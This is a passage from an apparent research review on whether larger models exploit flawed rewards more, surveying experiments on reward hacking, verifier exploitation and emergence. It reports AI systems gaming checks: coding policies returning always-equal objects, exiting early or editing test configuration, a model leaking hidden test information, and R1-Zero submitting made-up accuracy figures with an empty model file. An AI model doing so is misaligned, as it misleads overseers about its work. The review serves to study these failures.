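The constant is the same for all answers to a given prompt. The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward, and DPO adjusts them so that the answer people preferred has a higher implied reward than the one they rejected. With λ = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the difference between their implied rewards by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39.

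Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point, performed worse and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

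To measure how much the models relied on a crude cue, they calculated how much of the variation in implied reward could be predicted from answer length alone. Length predicted much more of this variation in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. They propose that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, which then mislead it on unfamiliar answers.

Two other results complicate this. At every model size, a tighter limit on how far the model could move from its starting point also increased its reliance on length, so such a limit doesn't prevent the problem. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also still overoptimised when length was penalised, so length can't be the only feature involved.

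It is also unclear whether size helps the network as a policy or as a reward model. In DPO, one network serves as both, so a larger policy comes with a larger implied reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models hold up better under optimisation, which alone could produce the pattern. The experiment therefore supports using larger models with these methods, but it can't show that a larger policy is safer when the reward stays the same.

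A larger model can rely less on one shortcut but more on another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a preprint that compared vision-language models with 7 and 72 billion parameters from one family. The larger model used language shortcuts, such as answering from the wording of a question instead of the image, in 4.7% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the smaller one. But visual sycophancy, or going along with the user despite what the image shows, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The preprint compared finished models rather than training them on a known flawed reward, so this is only an analogy.

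### Medical rubrics, from 7 to 32 billion parameters

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that larger models trained on a fixed, flawed reward earned more true reward but did not exploit the flawed reward at a lower rate. The models answered medical questions, each of which had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as a fact that the answer should mention. A language model called the verifier marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share that it marked as met.

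The researchers compared sizes by training policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three much stronger models from different companies, which played no part in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's score serves as the measure of true reward, and any difference from the training reward comes from the verifier's mistakes. Across the wider study, the verifier's most common mistake was crediting an answer for a criterion with several parts when it met only some of them.

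Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%.

The rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, so by the end of training, well over half of each policy's new credit was undeserved. The training reward, which is the proxy, reached similar levels at every size, but the panel's score, used here as the true reward, was higher for the larger policies. The gap between the two must therefore have been smaller in the larger policies.

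A larger policy can have a smaller gap but the same exploitation rate as a small one because the rate excludes credit from earlier in training. Suppose the verifier credits each policy with 60 equally weighted criteria, and the panel accepts 35 for the small policy and 45 for the large one. Their gaps are 25 and 15. If the panel rejects 6 of the 10 criteria most recently credited to each policy, both have an exploitation rate of 60%.

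Larger policies may have known more medicine before training. In that case, they earned more legitimate reward from the start, but all three policies still learned to exploit the verifier at about the same rate as training continued. Greater size would then raise the true reward without reducing exploitation of the verifier's flaw.

Raychev and colleagues also found that larger policies reached a higher true reward in creative writing, at least when the judge gave only a verdict.

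The panel's score is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a rubric can leave things out. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a strong verifier, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. The larger policies did better on the rubric, but their answers may not have been better overall.

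The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the comparison could also reflect luck in training.

### A signal for when to stop

Grading every check with three expensive models is impractical for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each check, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

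signal = average ln(probability without rubric) − average ln(probability with rubric)

The averages are per token, which is a word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step. If they are −1.5 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the signal is −0.6. If training raises the first average to −1.2, the signal rises to −0.3, which means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like the ones it writes when it knows the criteria. Those answers are a good target because the panel scores them highly throughout training. When the signal stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the verifier's reward is still rising.

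With the weak verifier, the signal and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the two smaller policies: step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the signal peaked at step 325, while the panel's score was highest at step 400, the last check. Stopping at the signal's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the training reward's peak would have given one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

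These losses are small because the panel's scores mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. The signal seems more useful on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the 7-billion-parameter policy lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450. But the signal measures progress toward the rubric, so it doesn't obviously protect against flaws in the rubric itself.

### Coding models that hack only above a certain size

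The strongest evidence against this view comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which trained models of different sizes on programming problems with the same flawed tests and training budget. A program could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or adding a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. A second, complete set of tests measured the true reward.

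The study counts a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones, where 1 means passing every test. By the end of training, the hack rate was 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.65 at 14 billion. Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend. The study's plan also included a 32-billion-parameter model, but the reported size comparison covers only these three.

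The hack rate rises sharply between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the smallest model's rate may be low because it writes more broken programs. A program must pass most of the flawed tests to count as a hack, so broken programs lower both the hack rate and the true reward. The fixed training budget matters too, because the 14-billion-parameter model didn't begin hacking steadily until about step 164, and a smaller model might start later.

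The rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters is less certain. The 7-billion-parameter results match the study's results elsewhere for a model without instruction tuning, while the 14-billion-parameter results match those for its main model, which is instruction-tuned. If the comparison mixed the two kinds of model, instruction tuning may account for some of the increase.

The definition of a hack also misses partial exploitation. A program that scores 0.9 on the flawed tests and 0.05 on the complete ones counts as a hack, but one that scores 0.9 and 0.5 doesn't, despite the large gap. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of programs passing the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The comparison across sizes gives only hack rates, so it can't show whether the smaller models ended up with a higher or lower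 true reward.

*Countdown-Code* found no simple relationship between size and hacking when models started without examples of cheating. Only two of its eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then took models that hadn't learned to hack, fine-tuned them on data that included some cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time the larger models took up cheating far more readily. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation, while two with 3 and 4 billion stayed below 20%.

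### Comparisons between different models

The coding agents in *SpecBench* also support the view that capability helps. The gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests shrank as their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went up. But the gap never disappeared, and it grew with the amount of code a task required. If developers give more capable models longer tasks, they could lose some of the improvement.

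But these agents differ in much more than capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates measured on different models, because the rates also depend on training, prompting and the mix of tasks. It cites one benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This 23-fold difference within one model family is much larger than the difference between the smallest and largest models in any of the size comparisons above.

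## Why the experiments on size disagree

The experiments disagree partly because "size" meant different things in each. Pan and colleagues trained networks from random parameters, so a larger network could learn more but had no head start. The language-model studies began with pretrained models, and a larger pretrained model has already learned more, including more about how to exploit a reward. The studies also used different rewards and compared their policies at different points.

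| Study | Policy sizes (parameters) | Starting point | Reward | Task | Compared at | Larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 100- to 10,000-fold range | Random parameters | Hand-written | Long sequences of actions | After training | Lower true reward in five of nine cases |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Pretrained | Learned | Single answers | Equal KL | True reward peaked at almost the same KL |
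| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Pretrained | Implied by the policy itself | Single summaries | Equal penalty | Less overoptimisation |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | Pretrained | Hand-written | Single answers | Equal passes through the data | Less hacking |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Pretrained | Language model applying a rubric | Single answers | Roughly equal steps | Same exploitation rate, higher true reward |
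| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Pretrained | Learned | Single stories | Equal steps | Higher peak but earlier decline, with reasoning judges |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | 1.5 to 14 billion | Pretrained | Flawed tests | Single programs | Equal training budget | More hacking |

No single column of the table explains the results. Pan and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found opposite trends, although both used hand-written rewards. Yao and colleagues and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also found opposite trends, although both trained pretrained models to give single answers. Only Pan and colleagues started from random parameters, and only they used long sequences of actions, so the table can't show which of those two differences matters.

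### What a larger model does before training

In pretrained models, size may matter mostly because it affects how the model behaves before reinforcement learning begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best evidence. It trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with known loopholes, then simulated the training without representing the network. For each problem, the simulator tracks only how training changes the probabilities that the model writes a correct program, a cheat or something else.

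Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. They then used it, with the larger model's starting probabilities and training settings, to predict the step at which half of the larger model's programs would be cheats. Its predictions of the median step were off by 11.3% on average. Rules fitted to the smaller model should have worked badly if the larger one had learned to cheat in a fundamentally different way. The result fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a larger policy differs mainly in its starting point, although the test covered only two model sizes and two loopholes.

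However, the starting rate of cheating wasn't enough to predict the outcome. In one comparison, the model that cheated more before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. The number of attempts per problem also matters, because training can reward a cheat only after the model has tried it. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains at least one cheat about 15% of the time, and a batch of 64 about 47% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem made cheating appear earlier. An engineer who reduced the number of attempts to fit a larger model into memory could therefore delay cheating for a reason unrelated to the model's abilities.

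### Whether size helps more with cheating or with honest work

The most plausible explanation for the opposite trends is that cheating took more skill in one experiment than in the other. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the main way to cheat was to refuse to answer, which takes no skill, so extra size could help only with honest work. The cheats in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* took some knowledge of programming, so a larger model could also be better at cheating. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the difficulty of the cheat.

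Thaman (2026) instead varied the difficulty of the honest work in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The benchmark gives language models a command line and tasks such as searching a large log file or speeding up a program. Models can also take shortcuts. In one task, a folder of the grader's data contains the answers, and a model can copy them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight.

The harder version of each task had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3's rate, for example, went from 0.6% to 3.9%. The models were the same in both versions, so size can't explain the increase.

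### The grader and the length of the task

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, changing the verifier that graded the policy affected exploitation more than changing the policy's size. With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate on medical questions ended near 65% whether the policy had 7 or 32 billion parameters. With a stronger verifier and the 7-billion-parameter policy, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% throughout training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the reference panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%, so a modest difference in accuracy led to a large difference in exploitation.

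But they tested the larger policies only with the weak verifier, whose mistakes a 7-billion-parameter model could already exploit. A larger policy might have an advantage against the strong verifier, whose remaining mistakes could be harder to find, but this experiment would not have shown it.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to cheat. If a model has a 2% chance of cheating at each step, it will cheat at least once in about 4% of two-step tasks and 13% of seven-step tasks. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps and found that exploit rates rose less gradually. They were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and then jumped at five.

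Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, which is the first that the model can't check for itself because the grader uses hidden data. Task length may therefore matter less than whether the model can check its own work. None of the experiments in the table varied both policy size and task length, so it is possible that size does harm mainly in long tasks like those of the 2022 study.

### How the point of comparison can reverse a result

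Two policies can respond identically to a flawed reward and still appear to differ if one moves away from its starting point faster. In the invented example below, both policies gain the same true reward at any given KL divergence from their starting points, but the larger one moves away twice as fast.

| Training step | Small policy: KL | Small policy: true reward | Large policy: KL | Large policy: true reward |
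|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.6 |

Both policies have a true reward of 1.0 at a KL divergence of 10, so a researcher who compares them at equal KL would conclude that size makes no difference. The larger policy would look better if both runs were stopped at step 100 and worse if they were stopped at step 500. If the proxy reward is still rising, say to 1.6 for the small policy and 2.3 for the large one, the last row shows the same pattern as the harmful cases in the 2022 study. Taking each policy at its highest proxy score, as Pan and colleagues did when they measured correlations, would give the same row.

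A difference in speed might explain why Raychev and colleagues' larger policy declined earlier. But larger policies don't always move faster. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest policy moved furthest. If the speeds in the example were swapped, the small policy would look worse at step 500.

Small differences in training length can matter too. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run 20% longer would have ended with about 44% more divergence.

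Equal KL isn't always the right comparison, though. An engineer with a fixed training budget wants to know how each policy will behave when training ends. If larger policies move away from their starting point faster because they are larger, comparing them at equal KL hides a real effect of size. KL divergence also can't be used to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. And for a network that starts from random parameters, distance from the starting point mostly reflects learning the task.

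Training runs with the same number of steps can still differ in other ways. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines models whose reward comes from another AI model. When the researchers trained on a random fifth of the data and kept the other settings the same, the training reward rose faster, but accuracy on new prompts was worse. Yao and colleagues used the same data and learning rate at every size, but they prepared the baseline at reduced numerical precision for the smallest model only, which may have weakened it before reinforcement learning began.

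Several of these comparisons also rely on a single run per size, so luck can affect their results. Deng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight sets of training settings. When they used five of the runs to predict the median onset of cheating in the other five, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. If other experiments vary as much, a difference of 50 steps between the peaks of two single runs means very little.

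### Reinforcement learning apart from size

Two DeepSeek models of the same size had very different exploit rates on Thaman's standard tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining, with 671 billion parameters. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

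One of R1-Zero's exploits was in a task to train and evaluate a small prediction model. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the trained model. It then submitted made-up but plausible accuracy figures with an empty model file.

R1-Zero solved 81.2% of tasks and V3 solved 77.8%, so a difference in general ability probably doesn't explain the gap in exploitation. But reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example answers, which may have taught V3 to do tasks in the ordinary way. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational.

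Thaman reports V3 exploit rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for the four types of task, but these can't be simple percentages of attempts. Under the design described, each type had fewer than 100 scored attempts per model, so even one exploit would give a rate above 1%. The overall gap is wide enough to remain despite this problem, but the close agreement between the four types shouldn't count for much.

Experiments that follow a single policy through training give cleaner evidence that the amount of reinforcement learning matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier, the 7-billion-parameter policy's exploitation rate on science questions rose from 63% to 75% during training, and its rate on medical questions also rose. The number of parameters and the verifier stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase.

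### Frontier systems

The most capable commercial models differ in size, training data, reinforcement learning and safety training all at once. The table gives Thaman's results for six of the 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o and o3 are from OpenAI, and the Claude models are from Anthropic.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
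| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard tasks, while o3 did so nearly 12% of the time. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is about 0.26, which with so few models is compatible with no relationship. Thaman argues that the difference depends on how heavily a model's training relied on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The pattern holds among the models from each of the four companies, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to test this explanation properly.

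Newer models cheat too. METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

This cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR doesn't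 consider any of these figures robust.

A graph of cheating against capability could mislead because measured capability depends on how cheats are scored. If cheats count as successes, a model that cheats more will look more capable, which creates a correlation even if ability has no effect on cheating. If they count as failures, the same model will look less capable. METR judges from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol isn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, so the model's record level of cheating probably isn't due to exceptional ability alone. METR also believes prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, and it can count only the cheating it detects.

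The same model can exploit flaws at different rates depending on its settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models do so more often when set to reason for longer, which doesn't change the network. The paper also finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases exploitation. But without access to the companies' training data, its researchers can't tell whether the models learned specific exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* instead uses smaller open models trained for the study, because companies' undisclosed methods make it impossible to isolate the effect of optimising a reward.

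### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary the policy's size, the amount of training and the flaw in the reward independently. Programming problems would suit it well, because a complete set of hidden tests can measure true reward easily and fairly exactly. The policies should come from one family of models pretrained on the same data, in at least three or four sizes.

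Researchers would train models of each size on three versions of the reward: one with no known flaw, one with a flaw that even the smallest model can exploit, and one with a flaw that takes skill to exploit. They could choose the learning rate for each size using the version with no known flaw, so that no size was at a disadvantage. They would save copies of each policy throughout training and measure true reward, proxy reward, cheating and KL divergence for every copy. They could then compare the same runs at equal numbers of training steps, at equal KL divergence and at each run's highest proxy score.

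If larger policies ended up with less true reward under both flaws, at equal KL as well as at equal steps, that would strongly support the view that capability itself makes a flawed reward more harmful. If they did worse only under the flaw that takes skill to exploit, the effect of size would depend on the kind of flaw. If policies of different sizes differed at equal steps but not at equal KL, the cause would be how fast their KL grows.

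This would still leave out policies trained from random parameters. A second experiment could train networks of several sizes on the 2022 study's traffic simulation, with short and long time limits, to see whether size does more harm in longer tasks.

Deng and colleagues have come closest to the first experiment, with 325 runs that varied model size, attempts per problem, learning rate and the order of problems. But they used only two model sizes, and they mainly measured when cheating became common, not how far the true reward fell.

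Such an experiment would take much more computing time with larger models. Deng and colleagues' runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total. Mahmoud and colleagues' hardware and training times imply about 580 GPU-hours for one run at 7 billion parameters, 960 at 14 billion and 3,070 at 32 billion. Running those three sizes on three rewards, with five repetitions each, would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, not counting grading.

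## Whether the fall in true reward can be predicted

Training the largest models is expensive, so developers want to predict from small agents how a large one will respond to a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues argue that phase transitions make these predictions unreliable, but Gao and colleagues found that the true reward in their experiments followed smooth curves, which they could extend well past their data.

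### The argument against extrapolation

Suppose networks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parameters earn true rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Extrapolating the trend gives 13 at a million parameters. But if the million-parameter network learns a different strategy, such as stopping on the ramp instead of merging, its true reward might be 4. This drop can't be predicted from the first three results, because all three networks used the old strategy. Pan and colleagues reported such a threshold in four of their nine cases, and concluded that good behaviour in smaller agents is poor evidence about larger ones.

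*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term "phase transition" in much the same way, for a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. This definition combines two claims, that the change is sudden and that it is unpredictable, but a change can be one without the other. Water boils suddenly but at a known temperature, and a gradual change can surprise a researcher who has seen only the start of it. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 0.44 at distance 0.5 and 0.75 at distance 1. A straight line through those points predicts 2.6 at distance 4, where the true score is 0.

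### An advance prediction

Gao and colleagues avoided that mistake because they used a suitable curve. They chose its formula from best-of-n results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted, in advance, the results up to n = 60,000. Because the formula's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, Gao and colleagues could also predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes.

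The prediction extended over a fairly small range, because sampling 60 times as many answers increases the distance d by only about 30%, from about 2.4 to 3.2. The researchers also excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they barely beat chance and didn't fit the trend. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and the ones they tried underestimated it at large distances.

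The smooth curves describe how true reward changes with more optimisation or a larger reward model, whereas Pan and colleagues' thresholds appeared as the agent grew. The experiments behind the curves used only two policy sizes, too few to fit a curve for agent size, so both groups could be right.

Deng and colleagues provide a better test of prediction across agent sizes, because they fitted a simulator to a small model and applied it to a larger one. They used it to rank eight sets of training settings by how soon cheating would take over, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual one. Predicting the ranking from five real runs with each set of settings gave a correlation of only 0.67. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, and in further runs the chosen orders delayed the takeover by 96.6%.

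So it can be possible to predict that cheating will take over. But the researchers already knew the loopholes and could detect their use. Pan and colleagues are worried about cases where the larger model finds a loophole that the smaller one never used. The simulator would have had no data on such a loophole.

### Gradual changes that look sudden

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case about language models that seemed to acquire new abilities all at once. Suppose the task is to write a five-digit sum, and larger models are steadily more likely to get each digit right:

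| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

If a researcher gives credit only for perfect answers, an ability seems to appear between the second and third models, even though counting wrong digits shows steady progress. On arithmetic tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in GPT-3 models disappeared when they scored answers by the number of edits needed to correct them. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under one of two all-or-nothing measures. The researchers also attribute the apparent jumps to testing too few large models and to small test sets, on which a weak model that occasionally succeeds can score zero.

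All-or-nothing scoring can't explain much of the 2022 result, because commute time and acceleration are continuous quantities. It may explain more of the sharp rise in the coding models' hack rate between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, because a program counted as a hack only if each of its two test scores fell on the required side of a fixed cut-off.

The small number of network sizes is a more serious concern for the 2022 study. If ten networks are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 10,000-fold range, each has about 2.8 times as many parameters as the one before. A drop in true reward between two neighbouring sizes can look sudden on the graph even if the reward declines gradually at the sizes in between.

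Later work showed that not every jump depends on the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions at different points in training. Performance improved suddenly once the models' prediction error on ordinary text fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability given to the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know whether the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

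### Jumps that depend on luck

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small language models from different random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful models and the average accuracy rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split.

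This experiment also had a real threshold, since models with a single layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. But the threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a graph with one model per size would have shown it in the wrong place.

The same could be true of the on-ramp agents. Suppose the chance that training produces the stopping strategy is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing network sizes. If the mean commute is 50 seconds with merging and 91 seconds with stopping, the expected commute rises steadily from about 54 seconds to 87. A researcher who trains one network at each size will see only commutes of 50 or 91 seconds, and may conclude that there is a threshold at the size where 91 first appears.

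Average performance can even fall with size while the successful models keep improving. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found size ranges where average accuracy fell because fewer models succeeded, although those that did were no worse. Average true reward could likewise fall because larger agents end up with a bad policy more often, rather than because the policies themselves have changed.

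*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness during training. In language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds, abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times. They appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to.

If luck explains the thresholds, researchers could in principle predict the risk by training many small agents and tracking how the share of bad ones changes with size. This requires many runs when bad outcomes are rare. If one run in ten produces a harmful policy, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will produce one. Even if the average changes smoothly with size, a developer who deploys a single agent can't use it to determine whether that agent will merge.

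### When a change of strategy makes a real jump

Even with perfect measurement and no luck, true reward can drop suddenly when an agent switches between two distinct strategies. In the simplified merging task, merging gives a mean speed of 20 metres per second. Suppose larger networks get steadily better at the stopping strategy, and each network uses whichever strategy gives the higher mean speed:

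| Network | Mean speed if it merges | Mean speed if it stops | Mean speed achieved (proxy) | Mean commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Second | 20 m/s | 19.5 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Third | 20 m/s | 20.5 m/s | 20.5 m/s | 95 s |
| Largest | 20 m/s | 22 m/s | 22 m/s | 92 s |

Between the second and third networks, the mean speed rises by 2.5% and the mean commute nearly doubles. The proxy reward doesn't jump when the agent switches strategies because it is the higher of two scores that each change smoothly, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see nothing unusual. The true reward drops abruptly because the two strategies have very different commutes at the point where their speeds are equal.

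This kind of jump happens only if the strategies in between earn less proxy reward. A car that waits a few seconds and then merges probably still slows the highway traffic, so small increases in waiting time would not lead the agent from merging to stopping. A language model that pads its answers can add a few words at a time, so its true reward is more likely to decline gradually. An agent can also switch gradually by choosing at random between two strategies. The car, for example, might stop in 10% of runs at first and 90% later.

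Finding a smoother measure also doesn't help much if the designer cares about the one that jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point about capabilities. A system's usefulness often depends on the all-or-nothing measure, and researchers may identify the smooth one only after the jump.

Agents can also change strategy during a single training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two coding models that first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to honest attempts, and later cheated successfully in a different way. Anyone extrapolating from the middle of either run would have predicted that the cheating would disappear.

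### True reward can fall and then recover

A fall in true reward isn't always permanent either. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how true reward changes as best-of-n sampling draws more answers. They rank all of a model's possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of n answers has rank u with probability density

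n × uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 1, every rank is equally likely. With n = 100, there is a 63% chance that the chosen answer comes from the top 1%. More sampling therefore moves the choice up the ranking, and what happens to the true reward depends on how good the answers are there. Khalaf and colleagues identify four patterns:

| As n increases, true reward | Among the lowest-ranked answers, true reward | Among the highest-ranked answers, true reward |
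|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | Rises with rank | Falls with rank |
| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Falls with rank | Rises with rank |
| Keeps falling | Falls with rank | Falls with rank |

This helps explain why small tests can mislead. Only about 1% of batches of ten answers include one from the top 0.1%, so a test with n = 10 gives almost no information about the answers that dominate at n = 10,000.

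In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, true reward eventually fell as more answers were sampled. With 50 answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from that 5%. From about 50 answers onward, a method that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer earned about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest.

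They also present a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once, provided it is bounded. This is too strong. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Answers sampled (n) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |

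The true reward rises, collapses and then recovers. The proof does not rule this out because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as rank increases. That assumption is reasonable for some proxies but not guaranteed.

In Gao and colleagues' sponge riddle, the gold score also fell and then recovered as they sampled more answers. But that was a single prompt, and their average curves rose and fell only once.

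A natural safeguard is to stop optimising the first time the true reward falls. This works well if the true reward rises and then falls for good, but if it falls before it rises, the rule stops at once and forgoes any later gain. In the example above, the rule would stop near n = 3 with a true reward of 0.61. Getting back to 0.61 after the dip would take more than 900 samples per prompt, so stopping is sensible unless the developer can draw thousands. At n = 5,000 the expected true reward is 0.99, but a developer at n = 30 would have seen no sign of this later rise.

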